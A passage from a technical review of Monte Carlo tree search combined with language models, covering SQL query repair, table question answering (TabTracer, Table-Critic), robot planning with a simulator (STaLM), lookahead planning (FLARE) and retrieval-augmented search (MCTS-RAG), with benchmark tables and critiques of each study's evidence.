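On a benchmark of real users' faulty queries, the full system repaired 58.70% of those in PostgreSQL, a common database system, while a version limited to a single path repaired 45.81%. Across all five parts of the benchmark, the tree added 9 to 27 percentage points. Removing the ability to run queries and inspect columns lowered the repair rate by 8 to 32 points, about as much as removing the tree.

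Huang and colleagues also tested the system on requests to a commercial log service with its own query language. They compared it with a simpler method, in which a model critiques the query without a tree. The table gives accuracy and average time:

| Model | First query | With a model's critique | With ACTS-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.77% (6 s) | 47.42% (27 s) | 53.61% (219 s) |
| o3 | 40.55% (18 s) | 51.89% (35 s) | 56.36% (277 s) |
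| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.68% (6 s) | 22.96% (13 s) | 23.85% (39 s) |
| XiYan | 13.40% (7 s) | 13.40% (16 s) | 13.75% (43 s) |

For GPT-5, the critique alone produced almost two thirds of the gain in about an eighth of the time. The two models that wrote the worst first queries gained almost nothing from either method. A model that writes this query language badly probably can't recognise a correct query either, which fits the earlier finding that search depends on the accuracy of its judge.

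It is less clear how well today's best models judge queries. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) tested models' error detection on 999 faulty queries and 1,019 correct ones. Depending on the model, they detected 19–33% of wrong columns, 34–49% of wrong values and 0–12% of missing subqueries (queries nested inside another). Running a query doesn't reveal these errors, though newer models may be better at detecting them.

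### Whether long reasoning replaces search

The first comparisons suggested that an external tree is still useful, even though a model that reasons at length can try and reject several approaches within a single response. On the 147-question sample, the small Qwen model with Alpha-SQL scored 64.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3% and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.8%. But the reasoning models got only a plain prompt, without Alpha-SQL's value search or feedback from the database.

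Later reasoning models have also benefited from outside help. *Rethinking Agentic Workflows* (2025) reports that o4-mini's score rose from 56.3 to 65.5 when it received worked examples and a procedure for dividing up the question. Of the methods tested, verifying the query helped most reliably, and writing several queries in parallel helped moderately. The gains of GPT-5 and o3 on the log service also suggest that outside help benefits reasoning models.

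Training a model specifically to write queries has raised accuracy more. Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct queries. On a corrected set of BIRD questions, it scored 91.4% with one query per question and no search, and 93.0% with a vote among 16 queries. Human experts scored 92.96% on a different set of BIRD questions. The best open system with a multi-step procedure, which used GPT-5.2, scored 8.4 points lower than the trained model.

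An accurate judge mattered in this training too. Zhu, Choi and colleagues had experts check 2,500 training examples, and the experts corrected errors in 61%. Training another model, Qwen3-235B, on the corrected examples instead of the original set raised its accuracy by 11–16%. For Kimi, the researchers also stopped relying on matching results alone and checked whether the two queries were equivalent.

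Tree search can also help train models, as Wei and colleagues describe. Zhu, Peng and colleagues, whose group also built Alpha-SQL, used MCTS to try out sequences of steps on training questions. Because the correct answers were known, they could keep sequences that reliably led to the right result instead of relying on agreement. They then trained a small model to choose the next step. With the same 32-billion-parameter model writing the queries, this system scored 71.2% on BIRD against Alpha-SQL's 69.7%, at about a seventh of the cost and in a fifth of the time.

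Other systems generate many queries without using a tree. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists 81.67% as the best published score on BIRD's official test, which differs from the corrected set that Zhu, Choi and colleagues used. The system that achieved this score, described in *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), generates candidate queries in two ways and selects one. Removing the generator that reasons before writing a query lowered accuracy by 4.89 points, more than removing any other component.

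So training has made explicit tree search largely unnecessary for questions like those in BIRD. The case for search is stronger with an unfamiliar query language such as the log service's, where there are few examples to train on and a capable model can test its queries against the data.

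## Questions about tables: tree search over executed operations

A model that writes a database query sees a result only when the query is complete, so a wrong clause can go unnoticed until the end. With a single table, a system can take smaller steps and look at the table after each one. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TabTracer*, combined this approach with MCTS. Each point in their search tree is a saved version of the table, and each branch is an operation that a program carries out on it. There are three operations:

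- `SelectColumns` keeps only the columns that the model names.
- `FilterRows` keeps only the rows that meet a condition.
- `GenExeCode` has the model write and run Python code, for counts, averages and anything else the other two can't do.

### Counting songs by month

One of their examples involves a table of songs with the date of each recording. To answer the question, a model has to count the songs recorded in each month, which gives nine for November and three for January. TabTracer works as follows:

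1. A program loads the table and notes its size, column types and missing values.
2. The model proposes up to three operations in order of preference. The program rejects any that name a missing column or repeat a known failure, and runs the first one left. Here it keeps the track and recording date columns.
3. The program saves the result as a new version, with a fingerprint computed from its contents. If the fingerprint hasn't changed, the operation did nothing and the program discards it.
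4. The model rates the new version from 0 to 10 and states whether the question is solved. The search divides the rating by 10 and adds it to the running average of every version along the path.
5. The cycle repeats. The next operations count the songs for each date and add up the dates in each month.

An older system, Chain-of-Table, also changes the table step by step, but it can't return to an earlier step. On this question, it took "month" to mean "date" and never grouped the dates.

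TabTracer could make the same mistake and recover from it. Suppose the two-column version gets a rating of 0.7, and the model then answers from the counts for single dates, which gets 0.3. The search updates the average V of the two-column version with each new rating R, where N is the number of ratings so far:

V ← V + (R − V) / N

The average falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If another branch now looks better, the search can load an earlier version and try that branch. If grouping by month then gets 0.9, the average of the two-column version rises to 0.63. The rule for choosing a branch is nearly the same as UCT. However, the published pseudocode adds one branch at a time and always continues from the end of a path, so it doesn't show when an earlier version gets a second branch.

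MCTS normally continues each new branch to an answer before scoring it. TabTracer scores each new version of the table immediately, which saves computation but requires judging whether a half-finished table is useful. The language model that proposes the operations also makes this judgement, without access to the right answer. In the experiments, Luo and colleagues limited each path to five operations and each question to fifteen cycles.

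### Accuracy and cost

The three test sets were TabFact, with 2,024 claims to mark as true or false, WikiTableQuestions, with 4,344 questions, and CRT, with 728 open-ended questions, many of them analytical. The comparison included plain prompting, in which the model simply answers, and a majority vote over five answers with written reasoning, neither of which could run code.

| Test set | Model | Plain prompting | Vote over five | Table-Critic | TabTracer |
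|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| CRT | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 49.0% | 49.6% | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| CRT | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 60.9% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| CRT | GPT-4.1 mini | 55.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 71.4% |
| WikiTableQuestions | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.7% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| WikiTableQuestions | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 56.2% | 59.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
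| WikiTableQuestions | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 75.9% | 77.9% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| WikiTableQuestions | GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

On TabFact, the three stronger methods all scored between 92.6% and 94.9%, and with GPT-4.1 mini the vote scored slightly higher than TabTracer. The clearest gains are on CRT, where TabTracer beat Table-Critic by 5 to 8 percentage points. The largest gain over earlier systems is 6.7% in the abstract but 7.4% in the main text.

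Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised scores with plain prompting by 12 points on CRT and 20 on WikiTableQuestions, but slightly lowered scores with TabTracer. TabTracer's executed steps seem to replace much of the reasoning the model would otherwise do.

*Table-Critic* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2025) is usually the strongest competing method. It starts from an answer by Chain-of-Table. The model judges whether the steps are right and, in a separate prompt, finds the first wrong step and explains the error. It then discards and rewrites everything after that step, for up to five rounds. Table-Critic also saves useful criticisms for later questions. Like tree search, it can return to an earlier step, but it follows only one path at a time.

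In their own tests of Table-Critic with Qwen2.5-72B, Yu and colleagues raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 68.3% to 77.2%. The criticism corrected wrong answers to 9.6% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 0.7%. Luo and colleagues measured 77.7% for Table-Critic with the same model, so they seem to have tested it fairly. Yu and colleagues also found that a vote over fifteen Chain-of-Table answers reached only 70.0%. But in the table above, a vote over five ordinary written answers did as well as Table-Critic with this model, so Chain-of-Table may be a poor method to vote with.

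On CRT with Qwen2.5-72B, TabTracer used about 5,900 tokens per question, compared with 27,700 for Table-Critic and 5,000 for the vote. Across all models and test sets, it used 42% to 85% fewer tokens than Table-Critic, a wider range than the 59% to 84% in the abstract. Luo and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to removing irrelevant columns early, which shrinks the table in every later prompt.

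Smaller tables may also explain much of TabTracer's accuracy. On WikiTableQuestions, it was at most about two points ahead of Table-Critic on tables of under 500 tokens, but 7 to 11 points ahead on tables of over 1,500. Luo and colleagues also report a 12% advantage on large CRT tables with open models. However, only eight CRT questions have large tables, so 12% is one question, and TabTracer was behind with GPT-4.1 mini.

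### Questions that need a calculation

To study numerical hallucination, Luo and colleagues scored questions with numbers separately, 204 from CRT and 2,229 from WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | CRT: Table-Critic | CRT: TabTracer | WikiTableQuestions: Table-Critic | WikiTableQuestions: TabTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.5% | 53.5% | 76.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 46.0% | 57.4% | 83.6% | 84.0% |
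| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 44.1% | 56.4% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.6% | 55.5% | 82.1% | 82.5% |

TabTracer leads on CRT by 9 to 12 points with every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though each gap is only about 18 to 25 questions. (The scores match whole numbers of right answers out of 202, so two questions may be missing.) More than four in ten of TabTracer's answers were still wrong, even though it could run code.

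The results on WikiTableQuestions are weaker than Luo and colleagues suggest. They describe the gains as "smaller but consistent", but Table-Critic did slightly better when Qwen3-32B's reasoning was switched on. Many of the questions may also not need a calculation. The 2,229 questions are the 51.3% of the test set whose correct answer contains a number, which would include questions that only require looking up the year of a match.

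Luo and colleagues conclude that TabTracer reduces numerical hallucination, but they measured only accuracy. They did not separate misquoted cells, like the data referencing errors that Yang and colleagues counted, from wrong formulas or abstentions. Some answers may have been marked wrong only for their form, since the scoring requires an exact match after punctuation and formats are tidied. In the songs example, Table-Critic's answer was close but failed because of its form.

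### What the ablations leave out

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much the results depend on it. Luo and colleagues removed each operation in turn and ran TabTracer on CRT again:

| Operation removed | Loss of accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| `SelectColumns` | 17–19 points | About 4,100 |
| `FilterRows` | 2–4 points | About 600 |
| `GenExeCode` | 2–4 points | About 1,000 |

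Without column selection, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 52–53%, about the same as the 52.8% that Qwen2.5-72B scored with plain prompting. The search, the scoring and the other two operations together therefore added almost nothing without column selection. The size of this loss is surprising, because Python code can drop columns too. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the irrelevant columns that stay in the prompt at every step.

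Removing code lowered accuracy much less, but only 28% of CRT questions need a calculation. If the whole loss fell on those questions, accuracy on them would drop by 7 to 14 points, about as large as TabTracer's lead over Table-Critic. Luo and colleagues don't break the loss down by type of question.

None of these tests removes the search or the judge, so TabTracer's results can't separate the contribution of tree search from that of executed operations and checks. Measuring the effect of the search would require a version that runs the same operations along a single path, and ideally another that runs several independent paths and takes a vote.

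Other figures suggest that TabTracer often did little searching. It used an average of 2.8 to 3.9 of its 15 cycles and finished 64% to 88% of questions within three. Each cycle runs one operation, so three cycles are just enough to select columns, filter rows and compute a result, which left little room to backtrack on most questions.

Row filters are the exception. With Qwen2.5-72B on WikiTableQuestions, only 27.6% of first attempts at filtering stayed on the path that led to the answer, compared with 77.5% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning off. So the search abandoned many filters, and a single path might have kept some bad ones, but the published results don't show how many wrong answers this prevented.

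### Errors that execution catches and errors it misses

Running each operation as code avoids most arithmetic errors, and TabTracer's checks prevent some other errors. The program rejects columns that don't exist and converts values to suitable types before filtering, to avoid comparing numbers as text. If a filter removes every row, the program returns to the previous version of the table.

As with database queries, these checks can't show whether an operation suits the question. Suppose the table of songs also had a release date for each track. A model that kept the release date column would get a valid table, count the songs correctly and report the wrong months. Its operations would pass every check, and the column's name would make the choice look sensible to a judge.

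Errors of this sort probably account for most of TabTracer's wrong answers. At least 99.7% of first attempts to run an operation succeeded, yet 28% to 30% of its answers on CRT were wrong. At least 98.9% of first column selections also stayed on the final path. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that column selection is solved, but the figure measures only whether the search kept the columns. A judge that can't recognise a wrong column would produce the same figure.

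*TaTToo* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that judges have this weakness. A model answered each table question 32 times, and a judge chose among the answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was built for mathematics and scores each step of reasoning. Human experts then examined 500 cases in which the judge had picked a wrong answer. They attributed 47.7% to finding the wrong part of the table, which includes wrong rows, wrong columns and mismatched units. They attributed another 34.3% to mishandling the right part, for example by leaving out a value, and 12.0% to reasoning that didn't involve the table.

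One question was about the average prominence of mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 metres high. Prominence is how far a peak rises above its surroundings. The model generated a step that focused on the country and elevation columns and left out prominence, the column it had to average. The judge marked this step correct. The mistake is plausible because the question also involves elevation.

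To test the judge further, Zou and colleagues took 500 responses and replaced the part of the table that the model had used with a random part of the same table. The judge's scores barely changed, so it was hardly checking whether the data suited the question. A judge built for tables may do better. They trained a smaller one that looks up cells and runs calculations as it checks each step. When this judge chose among 32 answers to each numerical question, accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 75.3% for the mathematics judge and 66.5% for a majority vote.

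### Separating search from scoring

In the same experiments, Zou and colleagues also used their judge for beam search, which scores partial answers, keeps the best few and permanently drops the rest. As they increased the number of candidates, average accuracy over five sets of table questions rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. When the same judge picked the best of several complete answers from the same model, accuracy averaged 54.2% with four answers and 60.0% with 32, so searching step by step brought no advantage here. This resembles the earlier results on database queries, where tree search did better only when the judge was about 90% accurate. However, beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped, and a search that can might do better.

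A system without any backtracking can also score well if it runs its operations and checks the results. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, score each version of a table with a formula instead of a model:

score = LCS(question, table text) / length of table text

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The table text repeats each heading, as in "Company is Birch, 2024 is 371". For the question "What was Birch revenue in 2024?", this six-word text shares "Birch" and "2024", so it scores 2/6, or 0.33. The full table of four companies shares the same two words but is 36 words long, so it scores 0.06. A version with only Birch's 2023 figure shares only "Birch", so it scores 1/6, or 0.17.

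The formula thus favours small tables that contain the question's words. It misses columns that express the same idea in different words, and a misleading column can score well if its heading appears in the question. In the mountain example, "elevation" would raise the score just as "prominence" would.

Kwok and colleagues tested the parts separately. These are some of the results for their version of Chain-of-Table, where MMQA is a set of questions that involve several tables:

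| Method | GPT-4.1 nano, WikiTableQuestions | GPT-4.1 nano, MMQA | GPT-5.4, WikiTableQuestions | GPT-5.4, MMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, without table operations | 44.9% | 22.8% | 78.4% | 67.1% |
| Executed operations, one path | 59.2% | 32.9% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| The same, with a vote over several paths | 63.3% | 49.4% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| One path, with the score shown after each step | 67.4% | 60.8% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
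| Several paths, weighted by score | 81.6% | 67.1% | 92.2% | 93.7% |

For GPT-5.4, most of the improvement came from working through executed operations, and voting added nothing. The smaller model gained more from the score. None of these methods returns to an earlier version of the table. Small differences between scores mean little, because GPT-5.4's scores on WikiTableQuestions match whole numbers of correct answers out of 51, although Kwok and colleagues describe samples of 200. If the sample was 51 questions, the gap between 88.2% and 90.2% is one question.

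The best evidence in favour of MCTS comes from a different task, writing reports with charts. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each branch adds something to a report, such as a chapter plan, a chart or a paragraph. The search then completes a draft and scores it. The model writes a database query for every number in the text, and the number counts as correct if it is within 1% of the query's result. The share of correct numbers contributes up to a quarter of the maximum score. The rest depends on whether the required chapters are present, whether the charts work and match the data, and whether the findings go beyond the obvious.

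Lin and colleagues tested versions with and without the search, all using DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o graded the finished reports out of 100:

| Version | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with code, without the new system | 62.7 |
| Same actions, one pass, no search | 64.5 |
| Search that picks branches at random and ignores the scores | 67.3 |
| Guided search, five drafts | 70.4 |
| Guided search, ten drafts | 77.9 |

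The actions alone added less than two points, and search guided by database checks added another 13.4. The grade for numerical accuracy rose by 13.7 points, to 73.1, while reports by human analysts got 91.2. But the version without search wrote only one draft, so some of the gain may come from choosing among drafts, which doesn't require a tree. Lin and colleagues didn't test the alternative of writing ten separate drafts and keeping the one that passes the most checks.

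The database checks also share a weakness with TabTracer's. The same model writes both the report and the queries that verify it, so if both rely on the same wrong interpretation of a column, the query may confirm the false figure.

Lin and colleagues do report hallucination separately from overall quality. In a manual review of 200 reports, they put numerical hallucination at 24.6%, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-R1 without the system. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of the reports or of all the errors found. If they are percentages of errors, the figure could fall because other faults became more common, such as the trivial findings that made up 31.0%.

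## Robot planning: tree search that checks plans against physical space

When tree search is used to write database queries or work through a table, its judge can miss a wrong step. Robot planning suits tree search better, because a physics simulator can test whether each movement is possible and whether the objects end up in the right places. In *Prime the search*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator this way to repair a language model's plans.

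Their system, STaLM (Search Tree augmented by Language Model), controls a simulated robot in a kitchen and a hall with a door between them. The robot can pick up an object, place it somewhere or open the door. STaLM works in four stages:

1. A motion planner, a program that computes paths for the robot's base and arm, finds a path to each object as if nothing movable were in the way. It then checks which objects the robot would hit and adds each collision to the prompt as a fact. `PickOccludedBy coke beef_grill` means that the grill blocks the way to the Coke.
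2. GPT-4 Turbo lists the likely difficulties and writes five plans. These name objects and places but not exact movements.
3. For each step, the program tries out exact movements, such as an angle for the gripper and a spot on the counter. It abandons a plan at the first step for which it finds no possible movement. If a plan reaches the goal, STaLM returns it.
4. If all five fail, the program puts them into a search tree and runs MCTS from there, for up to 30 simulations. The search can keep a plan's early steps, try other movements for the same step, or choose actions that the model never suggested.

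Each step has infinitely many possible movements, so the search limits how many it tries. It adds a new one only while the number already tried is at most 1.5 × n^0.15, where n is the number of visits to that step. A new step therefore gets two movements straight away and a third on the seventh visit, but a fourth would need 102 visits.

### A grill that blocks the counter

In one problem, the robot has to bring a Coke, a bottle of wine and a barbecue grill to counter 2. GPT-4 Turbo planned to open the door and then move the Coke, the grill and the wine, in that order. But the grill has to go last, because it is large and the counter has walls around it, so once the grill is in place the robot can't get the wine past it.

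The search gives 3 points for each object that reaches its goal and subtracts 6 for an impossible action. Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, the model's plan scores 3 + 3 − 6 = 0, while moving the Coke, the wine and then the grill scores 9. The failure lowers the average score of the steps that led to it, so the search tries branches in which the grill goes somewhere else first. It can still reuse the start of the model's plan, including opening the door.

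In a harder version, the grill starts on counter 2, where it belongs. The robot has to take it off, undoing a goal it has already met, before it can put anything else there. Lee and colleagues also tested a search whose hand-written scoring rule penalised such moves, and that search never solved this version.

### Which planning errors are hallucinations

A plan is a list of instructions, but it implies that each step will be possible when the robot reaches it. If a step turns out to be impossible, the plan can count as a hallucination. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, similarly describe language models' plans as often containing "mistaken or hallucinated actions". Lee and colleagues sorted the failed plans into three types, and the word "hallucination" fits some of them better than others.

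**Unmet preconditions.** In one response, GPT-4 Turbo stated that two bottles blocked the way to a salt shaker, then planned to pick up the shaker without moving either bottle. It also planned to put the shaker down twice in a row, although the robot's hand would be empty the second time. Both errors are intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict facts and rules in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also attribute this type of error to hallucination.

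**Misjudged space.** The plan for the grill is an example. The prompt listed which objects were in the way at the start but did not describe the shapes of the grill and the walls, so the model couldn't have worked out that the wine would not fit. Lee and colleagues blame the difficulty of describing shapes in words. But GPT-4 Turbo also noted beside the last step that the step achieved the final part of the goal. This claim was false and could not be confirmed from the prompt, so it is an extrinsic hallucination, whereas the plan without the note would be closer to a bad guess.

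A plan can **achieve only part of its goal** if every step works but the plan ends too soon, for example after moving four of six objects. This omission is a hallucination only if the model's output states that the task is complete.

Another response is harder to classify. The goal was to put milk and Coke on counter 2, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the prompt didn't define counter 2, assumed this was an error, and planned for counter 1 instead. This was an intrinsic hallucination if the prompt did define counter 2. Otherwise, the model should have asked about the missing counter, as with the spreadsheets that had missing columns.

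### Success rates and planning times

Lee and colleagues ran 50 trials of each of six problems. The time limit was five minutes for problems 1, 2 and 4 and ten minutes for the others. The table gives the success rate and the average planning time of successful trials:

| Problem | Tree search without the model | Model with retries, no tree search | STaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six bottles and shakers | 2% (229 s) | 100% (64 s) | 100% (31 s) |
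| 2. Shaker behind two bottles | 80% (94 s) | 98% (94 s) | 100% (54 s) |
| 3. Milk and Coke | 0% | 36% (261 s) | 84% (242 s) |
| 4. Plate and shaker, door closed | 20% (122 s) | 22% (163 s) | 96% (148 s) |
| 5. Coke, wine and grill | 0% | 36% (163 s) | 88% (233 s) |
| 6. The same, grill already on the counter | 0% | 36% (129 s) | 96% (166 s) |
| Average success | 17% | 55% | 94% |

The middle column shows the setup closest to using the model alone. GPT-4 Turbo received the same prompt but wrote one plan at a time. When the simulator found an impossible step, the model received up to two of its failed plans and tried again, up to five times. Lee and colleagues also found that STaLM succeeded less often without its fourth stage.

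The STaLM paper claims that STaLM outperformed every other method in success and speed, but the model with retries was faster on problems 5 and 6. Since the times cover only successful trials, that model may have been faster because it succeeded only on the easier trials.

The collision facts in the prompt also contributed to STaLM's success. With the tree search still running, average success fell to 65% when the prompt left out both these facts and the request to list difficulties. It was 66% with the facts alone and 56% with the request alone, so asking about difficulties helped only when the model had the data to identify them.

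How often a system calls the language model also affects whether it finds a plan in time. An earlier method, LLM-MCTS, calls the model in every simulation and solved none of the problems within the time limits. Each call took 10 to 20 seconds, so 35 simulations would take 6 to 12 minutes. Faster models would reduce this disadvantage.

### A simulator as judge

A language model that judges database queries tends to repeat its own mistakes. A simulator avoids much of this problem because the model's errors about the scene don't carry over to it. The simulator can test a step as soon as the model proposes it, and it compares the final scene with an exact goal, such as "the wine is on counter 2". Similarly, in *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning* (Kwon and Kim, 2025), a motion planner and a physics simulator check the movements, while a model that processes images and text guides the backtracking.

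A simulator's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances, though. It accepts a step when it finds a movement that works in the simulation, but it rejects a step if it finds none in a fixed number of tries, even if one exists. On problems 3 to 6, the model with retries often rewrote a plan that would have worked with more attempts to find the movements. STaLM can return to such a plan and make those attempts.

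Even with a good judge, a language model may not improve planning. Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, built 16 planners in which Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced parts of an engineered planning system, PDDLStream. In 4,950 runs, the versions without a language model were considerably faster, and no version with Gemini had a significantly higher success rate. On the hardest task, in which two robots collect samples and take photographs among obstacles, every version with Gemini succeeded less than 15% of the time.

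These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that PDDLStream averaged only 19%. Mendez-Mendez used different tasks, taken from the paper that introduced PDDLStream, so they may suit that system. The prompts also differed. In one of Mendez-Mendez's tasks, a red box blocked the way to the nearest blue box, but the prompt for writing plans didn't include this. STaLM's prompt would have listed it as a collision.

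When Mendez-Mendez added the objects' positions and sizes to the prompt, the versions without reasoning made more basic mistakes, such as trying to pick up a box before moving to it. STaLM's prompt includes only the result of the geometric calculation, that one object blocks another.

Reasoning before answering rarely helped. The versions without it did at least as well in 41 of 44 comparisons, because they proposed plans quickly and the planning system rejected the bad ones. But the system can't correct every false output, because its checks can show that a proposed plan fails but can't refute a claim that no plan exists. In 685 of 2,335 failures (29%), the planner gave up on a solvable problem by declaring that no plan or position was possible.

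### When the simulator's map is wrong

Lee and colleagues ran all their trials in simulation. They assumed that the system knows every object's shape and position and that every action has exactly the predicted result. They also fixed where the robot stands at each counter and where it grips each object. A robot in a real kitchen has to build its map from cameras and other sensors. If the map leaves out a glass behind the grill, a movement that knocks the glass over will pass the simulator's check. More search can't reveal the error, because every branch uses the same map. The street-map tests in LimoBench had the same limitation.

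Small errors in the map compound over a long plan, as a judge's errors do over a series of choices. If map errors gave each action an independent 2% chance of failing, GPT-4 Turbo's 13-action plan for problem 1 would fail 23% of the time (1 − 0.98¹³), even if the simulator had approved every step.

Lee and colleagues suggest tracking many possible versions of the scene and planning for all of them. A robot can also look again and replan after each action, which limits the damage from a wrong map but can't undo a spill. STaLM's 94% is therefore evidence that search can repair a model's plan when the map is right, but it doesn't predict how often a real robot would succeed.

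### Why the best-looking next step fails

Placing the grill second earns 3 points, the same as placing the wine second, and nothing goes wrong until the robot tries to put down the wine. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning often fails on long tasks in this way, because it amounts to choosing whichever next step looks best.

The proof uses a choice between two actions. Action A looks better but leads to no reward, while action B looks worse but leads to a reward of M one step later. A planner that picks the best-looking step gets no reward, however large M is. Beam search also fails if enough unrewarded actions look better than B to push it out of the beam. A planner that looks one step further ahead finds the reward.

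But a short lookahead can fail too, if the rewards lie just beyond its reach. In the worst case, the loss is at least:

loss ≥ R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

R is the largest reward for a single step, H is the length of the task, k is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the brackets mean rounding down. A planner that looks 3 steps ahead in a 20-step task can lose 4R. With the Coke in place, this planner would score "pick up grill, place grill, pick up wine" and "pick up wine, place wine, pick up grill" equally. It would detect the problem only once the robot was holding the grill.

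These proofs show that such failures are possible, not how often they occur. To measure that, Wang and colleagues used questions that require following several links in a knowledge graph. Each question came with a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. Their own method, FLARE, uses MCTS to look three steps ahead, takes only the next step, and then plans again. The accuracy figures are averages over four language models, each in two agent systems:

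| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered from first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A trap is a first step that scores well but makes the answer harder or impossible to reach. Looking ahead helped planners avoid traps, but even FLARE failed in about seven of ten cases after its first error.

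Unlike STaLM, FLARE uses a language model as its judge, which compares whole sequences of steps. It probably worked well here partly because the graph defined every possible move and always contained the answer. With an incomplete graph, the judge would also have to detect when no path leads to the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, using GPT-4o mini. An agent that chose one step at a time completed 61.3% of the tasks. An agent that used MCTS and committed to the whole plan completed 73.5%, and one that used FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting completed 77.4% without a search tree. It trailed FLARE by less than one task, so the results don't show that a model needs an explicit search to plan well.

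## Retrieval inside a tree search: questions that need several facts

The robot planner in the last section started with a full description of its scene. Many questions come with no data, and some need several facts that a single search of a document collection won't find. *AirRAG* (Feng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the mouth of the watercourse at Bartram's Covered Bridge in Pennsylvania. The bridge crosses Crum Creek, which flows into the Delaware River. But the question doesn't include the creek's name, so a model has to search for the name before it can look up the mouth.

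Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-RAG*, made fetching documents one of the moves in a Monte Carlo tree search. If a search returns a poor document, the program can go back and try another query. At each point in the tree, the model can take one of six actions:

1. **Direct answer:** it answers from what it has so far.
2. **Quick reasoning:** it adds one step of reasoning.
3. **Decompose question:** it splits the question into at most two parts and answers them from memory.
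4. **Retrieval reasoning:** it fetches documents and then adds a step.
5. **Retrieval decompose:** it splits the question and fetches documents for the parts.
6. **Summarised answer:** it combines the earlier steps and documents into an answer.

The first three actions come from rStar, an earlier tree search without retrieval. The search uses UCT to choose branches. The main experiments ran four simulations per question, with paths of up to five levels.

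### From an anthem to a form of government

One of the test questions asks what type of government a country has if its national anthem is "Le Mali". A path that uses the fifth action goes like this:

1. The model splits the question and first asks which country has this anthem.
2. It writes search queries and fetches the results.
3. It judges whether each result is useful. It keeps two that link the anthem to Mali and discards one about the country's leader.
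4. It concludes that the country is Mali, then asks what type of government Mali has and answers "semi-presidential republic".

Four of the example's eight paths end with the reference answer, "unitary semi-presidential republic". Of the other four, one ends with "a republic", one with "presidential republic" and two with "presidential representative democratic republic". The discarded result reported that a general was serving as interim president in February 2025, so the reference answer may no longer have been true.

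To choose a final answer, the program groups paths whose answers mean the same thing and holds a weighted vote:

score of an answer = total reward of the paths that reach it / total reward of all paths

The reward of a path is the product of the rewards of its steps. Suppose two paths end with "semi-presidential", one with step rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other with 0.7 and 0.6. Their path rewards are 0.72 and 0.42. A third path ends with "presidential" and has two steps at 0.9, for a reward of 0.81. "Semi-presidential" wins with 58% of the total reward, although the path with the highest reward ends with "presidential".

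Multiplying the rewards puts long paths at a disadvantage. If every step has a reward of 0.9, a one-step answer from memory has a weight of 0.9 and a five-step path has a weight of 0.59, even if every fact in the longer path was looked up.

### Retrieval and search, separately and together

Hu and colleagues tested two small models from 2024 on three sets of questions. ComplexWebQuestions needs several steps of reasoning over web text, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and FoolMeTwice has claims to verify. Their results include the four conditions needed to separate retrieval from tree search:

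| Model | Condition | GPQA | ComplexWebQuestions | FoolMeTwice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step-by-step reasoning | 35.0% | 34.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieval, one search | 40.6% | 44.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tree search without retrieval (rStar) | 32.3% | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both (MCTS-RAG) | 64.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Step-by-step reasoning | 28.7% | 27.7% | 56.5% |
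| Llama 3.1-8B | Retrieval, one search | 31.7% | 35.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Tree search without retrieval (rStar) | 28.7% | 37.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Both (MCTS-RAG) | 74.3% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

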